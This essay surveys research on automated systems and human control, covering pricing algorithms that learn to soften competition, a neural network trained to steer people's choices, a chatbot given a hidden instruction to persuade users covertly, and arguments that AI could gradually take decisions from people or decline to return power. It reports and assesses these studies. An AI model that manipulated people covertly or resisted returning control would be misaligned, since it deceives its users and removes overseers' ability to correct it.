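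The simulated programs learn slowly. Near the middle of the range of settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to stabilize. If a shop changed its price once an hour, that many rounds would take 97 years.

Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise long before learning finishes, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. But a program trained with one partner coordinates badly with another. When Calvano and colleagues swapped partners, Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso swapped partners without letting the programs relearn, and their measure of how far prices exceeded the competitive level fell by 80%.

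*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a similar breakdown when firms move pricing programs from a training environment to the market. It also notes that Q-learning programs don't collude if they keep experimenting enough, and that there is little evidence of widespread Q-learning in commercial pricing. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive pricing much faster in the same simulated market, though only in some of the runs. Slow learning may therefore have more to do with Q-learning than with pricing software in general. The simulations alone don't show how often real programs raise prices.

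### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from a real market, petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing behaviour changed abruptly. Most of the changes they found came at around the time the software arrived.

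Comparing those stations with the rest could be misleading, because a station might buy software for reasons that also affect its profits. For example, a manager who expects a nearby rival to close might invest in software and raise prices anyway. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since a national decision depends less on conditions around any one station.

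In the December 2020 version of their paper, Assad and colleagues reported that adopting the software raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors. If the software only predicted demand better, we would expect it to help stations without competitors too. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both adopted the software. In an earlier working paper, Assad and colleagues put that increase at 28% of the margin, not of the pump price. If a station makes 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase adds about 2.2 cents, or a little over a euro on a 50-litre tank.

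We would expect this pattern if programs had learned to stop undercutting each other, and it is the best reason to take the simulations seriously. The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers inferred who had adopted the software and did not observe how it worked, so they couldn't check whether it punished price cuts. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, write in their summary that adoption "may have softened competition".

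If the finding is right, the software directs the pump price in these markets. The manager could change the price but has little reason to, because it makes the station money. The driver has a reason to want it changed but can only go elsewhere, which doesn't help much if the other station uses the same kind of software. The company is still far from losing control of the software, which it could switch off tomorrow.

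### Rents and the law

Tenants in the United States accused dozens of landlords of using RealPage's revenue management software to fix rents. A federal judge in Tennessee has given final approval to settlements worth about $360 million, according to Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. The settlements cover people who rented homes in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025.

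Public authorities have brought a separate case in North Carolina. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports that the landlord LivCor agreed to pay $7 million in penalties and that another landlord, Willow Bridge, has since settled.

These settlements don't establish that the software raised anyone's rent. The official website for the tenants' case, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, stated before the final approval that the settling companies denied all wrongdoing and that the court had not decided who was right. The companies also agreed to change some of their business practices.

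The tenants alleged that the landlords and RealPage had conspired, and competition law has long dealt with conspiracies, whether or not they involve software. The law is much harder to apply to the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, where each firm has its own program and no one has agreed to anything. A regulator who searched those firms' emails would find no evidence of an agreement. A legal expert quoted by Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, said the settlement was "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

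### Training a network to steer a person

A pricing program affects people through a market. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to steer individuals directly.

Their main task was very simple. A participant chose between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right, again and again. After each choice a smiley face meant that she had won a cent, and a sad face meant that she had won nothing. The network, which the researchers call the adversary, decided before each choice which squares would pay. Its aim was to make her choose one particular square, the target, as often as possible. It couldn't simply put all the money there, because it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game. In symbols, it had to maximise

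$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[a_t = \text{target}]$$

where *a* is the participant's choice in round *t* and the bracket counts 1 if she chose the target and 0 if she didn't.

Training the adversary took far more practice games than people could reasonably play. So the researchers first trained another network to predict human choices, using data from 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game. The adversary practised on this simulated player and received a point whenever that player chose the target.

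The researchers then tested the adversary on 157 real people, who chose the target 70% of the time. With equal rewards on both sides, one might have expected 50%. The adversary did slightly better against the simulated player, at 76%.

In simulated games, the adversary typically began by rewarding the target several times in a row, until the player settled on it. After that, an occasional reward was enough to keep the player there. Meanwhile, the adversary used up the other square's 25 rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player seldom found out about them. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, win nothing and go back, so the adversary put a reward there just after they had left.

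This took little computing power. The network that predicted people's choices had at most ten units in its memory layer, and the adversary was a small network of three layers. In another experiment, the adversary did not receive participants' responses. Participants had to press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one, and the adversary could change only the order of the shapes. Participants made an average of 11.7 errors with the adversary's order, compared with 9.5 with a random order.

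The participants presumably didn't care which square they clicked, and a wrong choice cost them at most a cent. They also couldn't ask a friend or look up the odds, and the adversary controlled every consequence of their choices. The result therefore doesn't show that a network could make people choose a particular career or president 70% of the time. Even under these conditions, participants chose the other square in 30% of rounds, so the adversary influenced their choices but can't be said to have directed any one of them.

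The method also depends on data about how people behave in the same task. An adversary trained on Q-learning programs reached only 58% when tested on the simulated human player. Gambling and shopping apps probably come closest to laboratory conditions, since their owners have long records of customers' choices, set the rewards and see each response immediately. But customers can delete an app, and they have more than a cent at stake.

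### What a social media feed puts first

Social media companies control something in between a price and a smiley face, which is the order in which people see posts. A common way to set the order is to predict how likely a user is to react to each post in various ways, and then add up the predictions with a weight for each reaction:

$$\text{score} = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability of a reaction, such as a like or a reply, and *w* is the weight the company gives that reaction. The highest-scoring posts go to the top.

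A user might have a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. For an angry post about politics, the chances might be 5% and 4%. If a feed counts a like as 1 point and a reply as 10, the photo scores 0.30 and the angry post 0.45, so the feed shows the angry post first. If a reply counts for only 3, the photo scores 0.23 and the angry post 0.17, so the photo comes first. An engineer who raised the weight on replies from 3 to 10 to encourage conversation would also promote angry political posts, perhaps without meaning to.

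Researchers disagree about how much this ordering affects what people think. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. According to results published in 2023, the change greatly affected how much political content these users saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

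Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching an algorithm off might not reveal the effects of switching it on. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, some had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching in both directions.

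People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became somewhat more conservative on current issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On a combined index of political attitudes they moved by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. They also used X more, but their party loyalties and their feelings towards the other party did not measurably change.

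As in the Meta study, switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had changed which accounts people followed. It promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news media, and people who used it began to follow conservative activists. Those who later went back to a chronological feed still followed these accounts, so they kept seeing their posts.

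This explanation could reconcile the two studies, because most of Meta's users had spent years with the algorithm before it was switched off. But the platforms also differ, so the explanation isn't certain. Only about 1,200 of the participants on X had started with the chronological feed. They had opted out of the default, so they may not react to the algorithm as most people would.

The feed clearly directs which posts people see first, because few users could say what it has left out, let alone put it back. It seems only to influence their opinions, and fairly weakly over seven weeks. But the experiment also shows that turning a system off may not undo what it has already done.

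### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

A chatbot can change minds by arguing, which a feed cannot do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports survey experiments with 19,145 people in which leading chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But most such experiments require participants to discuss politics with the chatbot, and few people do that by choice.

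Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

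The researchers translated the results into votes on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero. On a more sensitive scale of three questions, the effect was statistically significant but small, at 0.034 standard deviations. The one open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points, and by 0.36 standard deviations on the three-question scale.

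One reason for the difference is that the hidden instruction rarely had a chance to work. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Among participants whose chatbot had the instruction, 40% never saw basic income come up.

The rarity of the hidden arguments only partly explains the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received them, the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The arguments were short, with a median of 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Longer arguments would presumably persuade more people, but they would also be easier to notice. Participants already rated the chatbot with the hidden instruction as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

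The 21 points also call for some caution, because the researchers measured them immediately after the conversation. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to praise it. The effect on people's views shrank by about 40% over the next three weeks.

This is fairly good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change a nation's opinions by editing a chatbot's instructions. Stronger methods might still work, because the researchers deliberately kept the hidden arguments mild and did not train the model itself to be more persuasive, as a company could. They also note that even a small effect might matter in a close election.

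The simpler system seems to have had the larger effect. X's feed shifted an index of attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks, and the chatbot's hidden arguments shifted a different index by 0.034 in eight. The comparison is rough because the two studies asked different people different questions. But a feed can show people political posts every time they open the app, whereas a chatbot can argue about the economy only when someone brings it up. Frequent contact may therefore matter more than general ability for steering people who haven't asked for advice.

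### Who chooses the target

Another experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues shows how much a system's behaviour depends on the number it has to maximise. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back.

The researchers trained two adversaries by the same method. One had to make as much money as it could. It began with generous repayments, which encouraged people to invest more, then paid back less and less, and kept everything in the last round. The other had to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. It also encouraged people to invest, but then shared the proceeds, and the gap in earnings was smaller than when repayments were random. The two systems were equally capable, and whether participants were cheated or treated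 fairly depended on the goal the researchers had chosen before the game began.

This supports the view that owners hold the power over such systems, but an owner who chooses a target doesn't choose everything that follows from it. The owner of a petrol station who buys software to raise profits gets higher profits, and may never learn that the software raised them by ceasing to compete. With feeds, it is even less clear that the owner chose the result. The conservative tilt of X's algorithm in the 2023 experiment may not have been Elon Musk's doing, although he had already bought the company. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the feed algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016, long before Musk owned it, already favoured right-wing content. Possibly nobody at the company chose that, and it came from a target unrelated to politics.

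When an owner does choose a political target, people may find out quickly. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and newspapers soon reported it. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could catch subtler attempts by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers. Regulators could do something similar with pricing software. Calvano and colleagues point out that a court can order a firm to hand over its program for testing in a copy of the market, which nobody can do with a human manager. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results suggest that forcing a price cut and watching for retaliation would not be enough of a test. Feeds are harder to check because every user sees a different one. To find out what X's algorithm was promoting, Gauthier and colleagues had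 to pay several hundred people to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts on their screens.

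## Why delegated decisions are hard to take back

A petrol company can switch off its pricing software, and a parliament can repeal the law that makes a score binding. As long as such steps stay easy, nobody has lost control in the strict sense. But delegation can become harder to reverse over time. People may forget how to do the work, or the work may become too fast for them to follow. Organisations may restructure around the software, and a firm that goes back to human judgement may lose out to rivals that don't.

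### Losing the skill

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the video and draw a box around anything suspicious. Doctors judge their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

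Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative decline of about 21%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

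The study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and these patients may have differed from earlier ones. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and other factors, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences probably remained. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how many adenomas doctors find.

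At the same centres, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before it was introduced. This drop is hard to explain by lost skill alone. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the software may not have helped much. After adjustment, the difference could also have been due to chance.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that if using the software makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare doctors' work with and without it will exaggerate its benefit. In Poland, the software seemed to raise detection by 2.9 percentage points over unaided work in the same months, but detection with the software was still 3.1 points lower than unaided detection in the months before it arrived.

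Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, this share fell from 28.3% to 26.7% with the software, then rose to 27.2% without it. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5%, then fell to 36.3%. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

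Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary, which would make it easier to take a decision back. But the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that had installed the software in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the other rooms did not decline, and the doctors who had been best at the start got better. Regular unaided practice may have protected them, but the Polish doctors had that too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that existing studies don't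 establish how large or lasting such harms are, which seems right.

If skill does fade, even a narrow system can cause it, such as a program that draws boxes around polyps. Accuracy may matter more than generality. MIT describes an economic model in which people learn less for themselves when AI gives them very good answers. Their learning also adds to a shared stock of knowledge, so the stock shrinks even though each person gains from asking the AI. In the model, modestly accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off. A general system could have this effect in many fields at once, which would leave fewer people elsewhere who still knew how to do the work.

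### Trading too fast for people

People can also keep their skills and still be unable to use them in time. On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss, largely within half an hour. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, investigated jointly and concluded that one large sale had set it off. A fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If *V* is the volume in a minute, the program's sales in the next minute were

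$$s_{t+1} = 0.09\,V_t$$

Each minute, the program sold 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the minute before, so if 10,000 had changed hands, it sold 900. This works well if high volume means that many investors want to buy, but that afternoon high-speed trading programs were buying contracts and quickly selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. Volume rose although there were few lasting buyers, so the program sold faster as the market fell. An earlier sale of this size by the same firm, made partly by hand and partly with programs that took price into account, had taken more than five hours. This one took about 20 minutes.

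CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the contracts trade, objected that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was being carried out. The second figure is a weak defence, since the program was designed to sell at about that rate. But traders were already nervous that day, and the order probably wasn't the only cause.

The first effective intervention was an automatic exchange safeguard that paused E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Buyers then returned and prices began to recover. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the original program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in individual shares, some at one cent a share.

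In August 2012, staff at Knight Capital couldn't quickly stop losses caused by the firm's automated trading software. According to the SEC's order against the firm, an engineer had copied new code to only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the update activated an old function that kept sending orders after customers already had their shares. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading had begun, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too. The SEC put the loss at more than $460 million.

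In 1960, Wiener worried about machine owners who can't tell when to press the off switch. Knight Capital's staff knew something was wrong, but not which part of the system to switch off.

After the flash crash, regulators relied mostly on limits that people set in advance and computers apply. Since 2013, price bands have blocked trades at prices too far from a share's recent average, and the whole market stops for 15 minutes if it falls by 7%. This happened on four days in March 2020. A rule requiring brokers to have automatic checks on their orders was already in force when Knight's code failed, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million for breaking it. Limits can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, the price bands set off almost 1,300 halts, which made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

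None of the programs involved had any general ability. A more intelligent program might have reduced the danger by noticing that the buyers had gone. People kept control of the market as a whole because they could decide beforehand when trading should stop. But they could not go back to approving each trade by hand without slowing everyone down, and any firm that tried it alone would lose business.

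### When the service needs the software

Organisations also change to fit the software they use. They stop printing forms, move staff to other work and hire people who have never done the job without it. After that, switching off the software can stop the service.

In May 2021, criminals broke into the network of Ireland's public health service and encrypted its data. To contain the attack, the service switched off all its computer systems. Doctors and nurses went back to pen and paper, often without patients' records or earlier scans, and hospitals cancelled many appointments. The attackers handed over the key to the data within a week, but on 21 September the service was still working to restore the last 12 of its 1,087 applications. A planned shutdown would have been easier, because staff could have printed records and practised first. Most of these systems stored or moved information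 and made no decisions, so an organisation can come to depend on software that has hardly any intelligence.

People can depend on software in this way and still make the decisions themselves, as Irish doctors did when they relied on computers for test results but chose the treatment. Dependence affects control when people want to get rid of a system and can't. In 2025, for example, the British Post Office was still running its roughly 11,500 branches on Horizon, more than five years after it lost the court case over the software's bugs. Each branch needed an accounting system, and the project to build a replacement had run late and over budget.

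The Post Office stopped prosecuting sub-postmasters based on figures from its Horizon software long before it could remove the software. For the people whose freedom had depended on those figures, this change mattered more than removing the software.

### Why competitors drop human review

Suppose that two insurance companies use software to settle claims, and each pays staff to review the results. A company that drops the review can cut its prices and win customers from the other. This table gives one company's yearly profit, in millions:

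| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps review | 10 | 6 |
| Company drops review | 12 | 7 |

If the rival keeps its reviewers, the company earns 12 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping them. If the rival drops its reviewers, the company earns 7 by dropping its own and 6 by keeping them. Each company therefore earns more by dropping its reviewers, whatever the other does. So both drop them and earn 7 each, although they could have earned 10 each if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The managers may understand this and still have no reason to act differently.

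A rule that applies to both companies changes the result. If a regulator fines any company without reviewers 3 million, a company that drops the review earns 9 million instead of 12 when its rival keeps it, and 4 million instead of 7 when its rival doesn't. Keeping the review now earns more in both cases, so both companies keep it and earn 10 million each. The fine has to be more than 2 million for both to keep the review. At 1.5 million, a company would still earn more by dropping the review if its rival kept it (10.5 million against 10), but not if its rival had dropped it (5.5 million against 6), so we would expect one company to have reviewers and the other to pay the fine.

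The companies might also manage without a regulator if they compete year after year. Suppose each keeps its reviewers until the other drops them, and then drops its own for good. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of next year's profit. Keeping the review is worthwhile if

$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \geq 12 + \frac{7\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which is true when δ is at least 0.4. Most companies value next year's profit more than that, but each would also have to notice when the other stopped reviewing claims, and this is easy to hide. Once both had dropped the review, getting back to 10 would require both to rehire at the same time. If the experienced reviewers had retired by then, it might not be possible at all.

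*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies similar reasoning to individuals who use AI without checking its answers. Each saves time, but together they weaken the standards of knowledge they all rely on. Hila argues that shared norms and institutional rules can lead to a better outcome, much as the fine does for the insurers.

The insurers' numbers apply only if a reviewer costs the company more than she saves it. If reviewers prevented expensive mistakes or attracted customers, a company that dropped them while its rival kept them might earn 9 instead of 12, so it would have no reason to drop them. If reviewers introduced more errors than they corrected, as they can when a system is very accurate, customers might be better off without them. So competition doesn't always work against human oversight, and its effect depends on what the reviewers contribute.

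In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the same kind of argument about whole economies under the heading "Erosion of Control". Nobody in their scenario intends to give up control, but they expect companies that don't let AI guide their decisions to fall behind those that do. As AI speeds up business, companies would need more of it to keep pace, and people would lose the skills to take over again. Eventually nobody could switch the systems off without destroying livelihoods, and humans would become "passengers in an autonomous economy". Armed forces face similar pressure, since a country that removed AI from its military would be weaker than its rivals.

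Hendrycks and colleagues argue from incentives and don't document a case in which the whole process has happened. They compare AI to the power grid, which we also can't switch off without immense harm. The comparison supports their point about that harm, but people still decide how to run the grid, so we can depend on a system and still direct it. The argument also seems stronger for countries than for companies, because a government can impose a rule on two insurers, but no government can impose one on the armies of rival countries.

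This could go further with more general systems. The two insurers would face their dilemma even if the software were only a fixed formula, as long as it was cheap and roughly good enough. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that supervises departments and manages supply chains, which takes much broader abilities. Competition can push people out of only those decisions that software can make passably well, and the number of those decisions grows as systems become more capable.

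### A model of declining agency

If human control can slip away through many small, sensible decisions, it would be useful to measure how much is left. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measuring it with social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions.

Moon and Boudreaux's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a matter if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They measure how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

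In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten possible minimal coalitions. If two of the seats go to AI systems, only one of the ten is entirely human, but the AI systems still can't decide anything without a person. If a third seat goes to an AI, the three AI systems can outvote the two people, who can no longer decide anything by themselves. A minimal coalition has three members in every case, so someone who tracked only coalition size would miss the change.

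In the model, people can lose influence in three ways. An organisation can remove them from a decision, which Moon and Boudreaux call disenfranchisement. It can give AI systems a say, as the committee did. Or AI can control the agenda by choosing which options people see. If software rejects 197 of 200 candidates before a hiring panel votes on the other three, the software has made most of the decisions, even if the panel votes freely. Boudreaux says in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that this kind of control would be "practically invisible", because people wouldn't know what was missing.

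The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator would fit this description too, so whether AI has taken over depends on who is in the coalition.

In the interview, Boudreaux gives practical reasons why the end state would last, besides the structure of coalitions. People might have lost the skills to take over, removing AI from so many institutions would be costly, and AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back. The first two reasons could apply to a scoring formula, but the third requires a much more capable system that can refuse.

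The model is more useful for identifying what to measure than for forecasting, because it doesn't show how quickly real institutions are moving towards the end state, or whether they are moving that way at all. Somebody would have to observe who makes which decisions in an institution, since the formal rules may be misleading. For example, an official who always votes as the software recommends still formally counts as a member of the coalition. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, but a low rate of overrides can also mean that the system is seldom wrong.

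### Decisions that people took back

Governments and companies do sometimes withdraw automation, as Australia did with Robodebt. Some reversals have been quick. In August 2020, after the pandemic had forced England to cancel its school exams, the exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. It lowered almost 40% of them, partly based on each school's past results. After four days of protests, the government let pupils have their teachers' grades instead. It could do this because teachers had already submitted a grade for every pupil. If the regulator had calculated grades from past results alone, the government would have had no other grades to use.

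Zhou describes a three-month trial of polyp-detection software at Stanford's outpatient endoscopy unit. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with the software and 41.8% without it, and the unit did not keep using it. The doctors had little time to become dependent on the software, and the unit had little to lose by giving up a tool that didn't help. Giving up one that did help would be a harder test of whether delegation can be reversed.

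Institutions can also bring back a skill after dropping it. The US Naval Academy removed its course on navigating by the stars in 1998 because satellites made it seem unnecessary. It brought the subject back in the 2015–16 academic year because an enemy might be able to disrupt the satellite signals. The skill had not disappeared in the meantime, since the US Merchant Marine Academy had kept teaching it to students, who needed it to pass their licensing exam.

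## Whether many limited systems could add up to control over society

Many of the successful reversals relied on something outside the system, such as teachers' grades or a court independent of the Post Office. When software directs only one area, people can usually turn elsewhere for help. They would have fewer places to turn if AI also did most of the work in courts, companies, newspapers and ministries.

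*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many limited AI systems could together cause humanity to permanently lose its influence over its future, even if each did what its owner asked and none tried to seize power.

### Why institutions serve people

The economy gives people much of what they want because people do most of the buying and most of the work. Someone in a rich city can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. None of these people has to care about her. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and the share of GDP paid to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century.

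Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Many extended schooling and the vote partly because they needed skilled workers and willing troops. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. Culture depends on people as well, so a belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear with them.

People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but also simply by being needed. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed may matter more, at least for governments, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it. Their best evidence is the "rentier state", a country whose government gets most of its income from oil or similar sources. Such a government collects little tax from its citizens and tends to be less answerable to them. Profits from AI could have the same effect.

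The full argument makes six claims, and they require very different things of the technology:

| Claim | AI that would be enough |
|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it | None |
| They do so partly because people vote and shop, and partly because they rely on human work and thought | None |
| If they rely on people less, people lose influence and the results can drift away from what people want | Narrow systems in a single occupation; AI competitive at nearly everything across society |
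| Where an institution already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively | Narrow systems |
| Drift in one part of society can cause drift in the others | Narrow systems, and it also happens without AI |
| If they all drift together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes | AI competitive at nearly everything |

Narrow systems such as pricing programs and social media feeds can already optimize for a harmful reward. Harm also spread from one part of society to another long before AI. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes.

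Replacing people is much harder. Earlier machines took over weaving, washing and arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Suppose a company needs 100 tasks done and software takes over 90 of them. The company still needs people for the other ten, and it may pay them more because nothing gets finished without them. They can also go on strike. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise for some time as automation spreads, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. If that is right, we can't use rising wages to judge whether we are safe from being replaced.

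Most people can lose political influence without any intelligent system being involved. In a rentier state that lives on oil revenue, a ruler who needs only some oil workers and a well-paid army can ignore most of the population. A government that lived on automated mines and kept order with cameras and drones might do the same, using only narrow AI systems. The influence most people lost would then pass to the ruler and the remaining staff. For humanity as a whole to lose control, machines would have to replace the staff as well.

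### How one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues think that using one part of society to keep another in check may only move the problem from one to the other. If AI took most jobs, for instance, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then have to rely on the government continuing to act in their interest.

Suppose 100 citizens each pay 10 in tax, so their government collects 1,000. If it treats one of them so badly that she emigrates, it loses 10. If AI companies instead pay the whole 1,000 and the government gives each citizen 8, her leaving saves it 8, so it has a financial reason to want her gone rather than to keep her happy. In a democracy, voters could still punish a government that cut the payments, but they would have only the vote to rely on.

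Other remedies have similar drawbacks. A government that regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation gains power over what they hear. Giving voters more direct control over the government makes it more vulnerable to whoever manipulates the voters.

People might not feel any loss at first. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people get richer while machines make more and more of the decisions. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

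Absolute disempowerment seems the weaker part of the argument because it requires AI-run businesses to control a lot of property and governments to let them use it against nearly everyone. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen but don't estimate how likely it is.

### When machines are better at deciding

*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reaches a similar conclusion in fewer steps. It argues that if AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, people will hand it most decisions where competence matters. AI will also be able to take over some decisions that nobody gave it, by manipulating situations. It concludes that people will then have lost control of the future, and that the future will turn out badly by human standards.

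A narrow AI system is often cheaper and faster than a person, so it can take over many decisions even if its judgment is no better. A system could take decisions that nobody handed over only if it could outmaneuver people, which a formula for scoring benefit claims cannot do.

The weak point in this argument is the step from making most decisions to having control. AI Impacts itself gives the main counterargument, which is that people generally aren't disempowered by owning software that far outperforms them, even when it makes many decisions for them. A car's engine computer decides many times a second how much fuel to inject, so it makes far more decisions than the driver, but the driver still chooses where to go.

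This counterargument works best when the owner can judge the result, as a driver can tell whether she has arrived. AI Impacts also quotes an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. An honest manager and a clever thief could look equally good in interviews, trial periods and references, so the child has the power to dismiss anyone but doesn't know whom to dismiss.

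People could delegate almost everything and keep control as long as they could tell whether things were going well. They can judge this for a journey, and perhaps for home care, where someone who needs help showering knows whether a helper came. A country's investment policy is harder to judge because its results may take 20 years to appear and have many other causes.

### Many services or one general intelligence

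Neither argument requires a single machine that can do everything. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which companies build many AI services, each for a limited job. A translation service might contain a lot of knowledge about history, chemistry and psychology, but use it only to translate. Some services would develop new ones, so the range of jobs they covered could grow to include nearly everything. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services.

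Suppose an economy has 1,000 kinds of job and 1,000 programs, each able to do a different one of those jobs as well as a person but none of the others. An employer who could use all the programs would have no more need for people than an employer with one machine that could do every job. The argument about gradual disempowerment works equally well in both cases.

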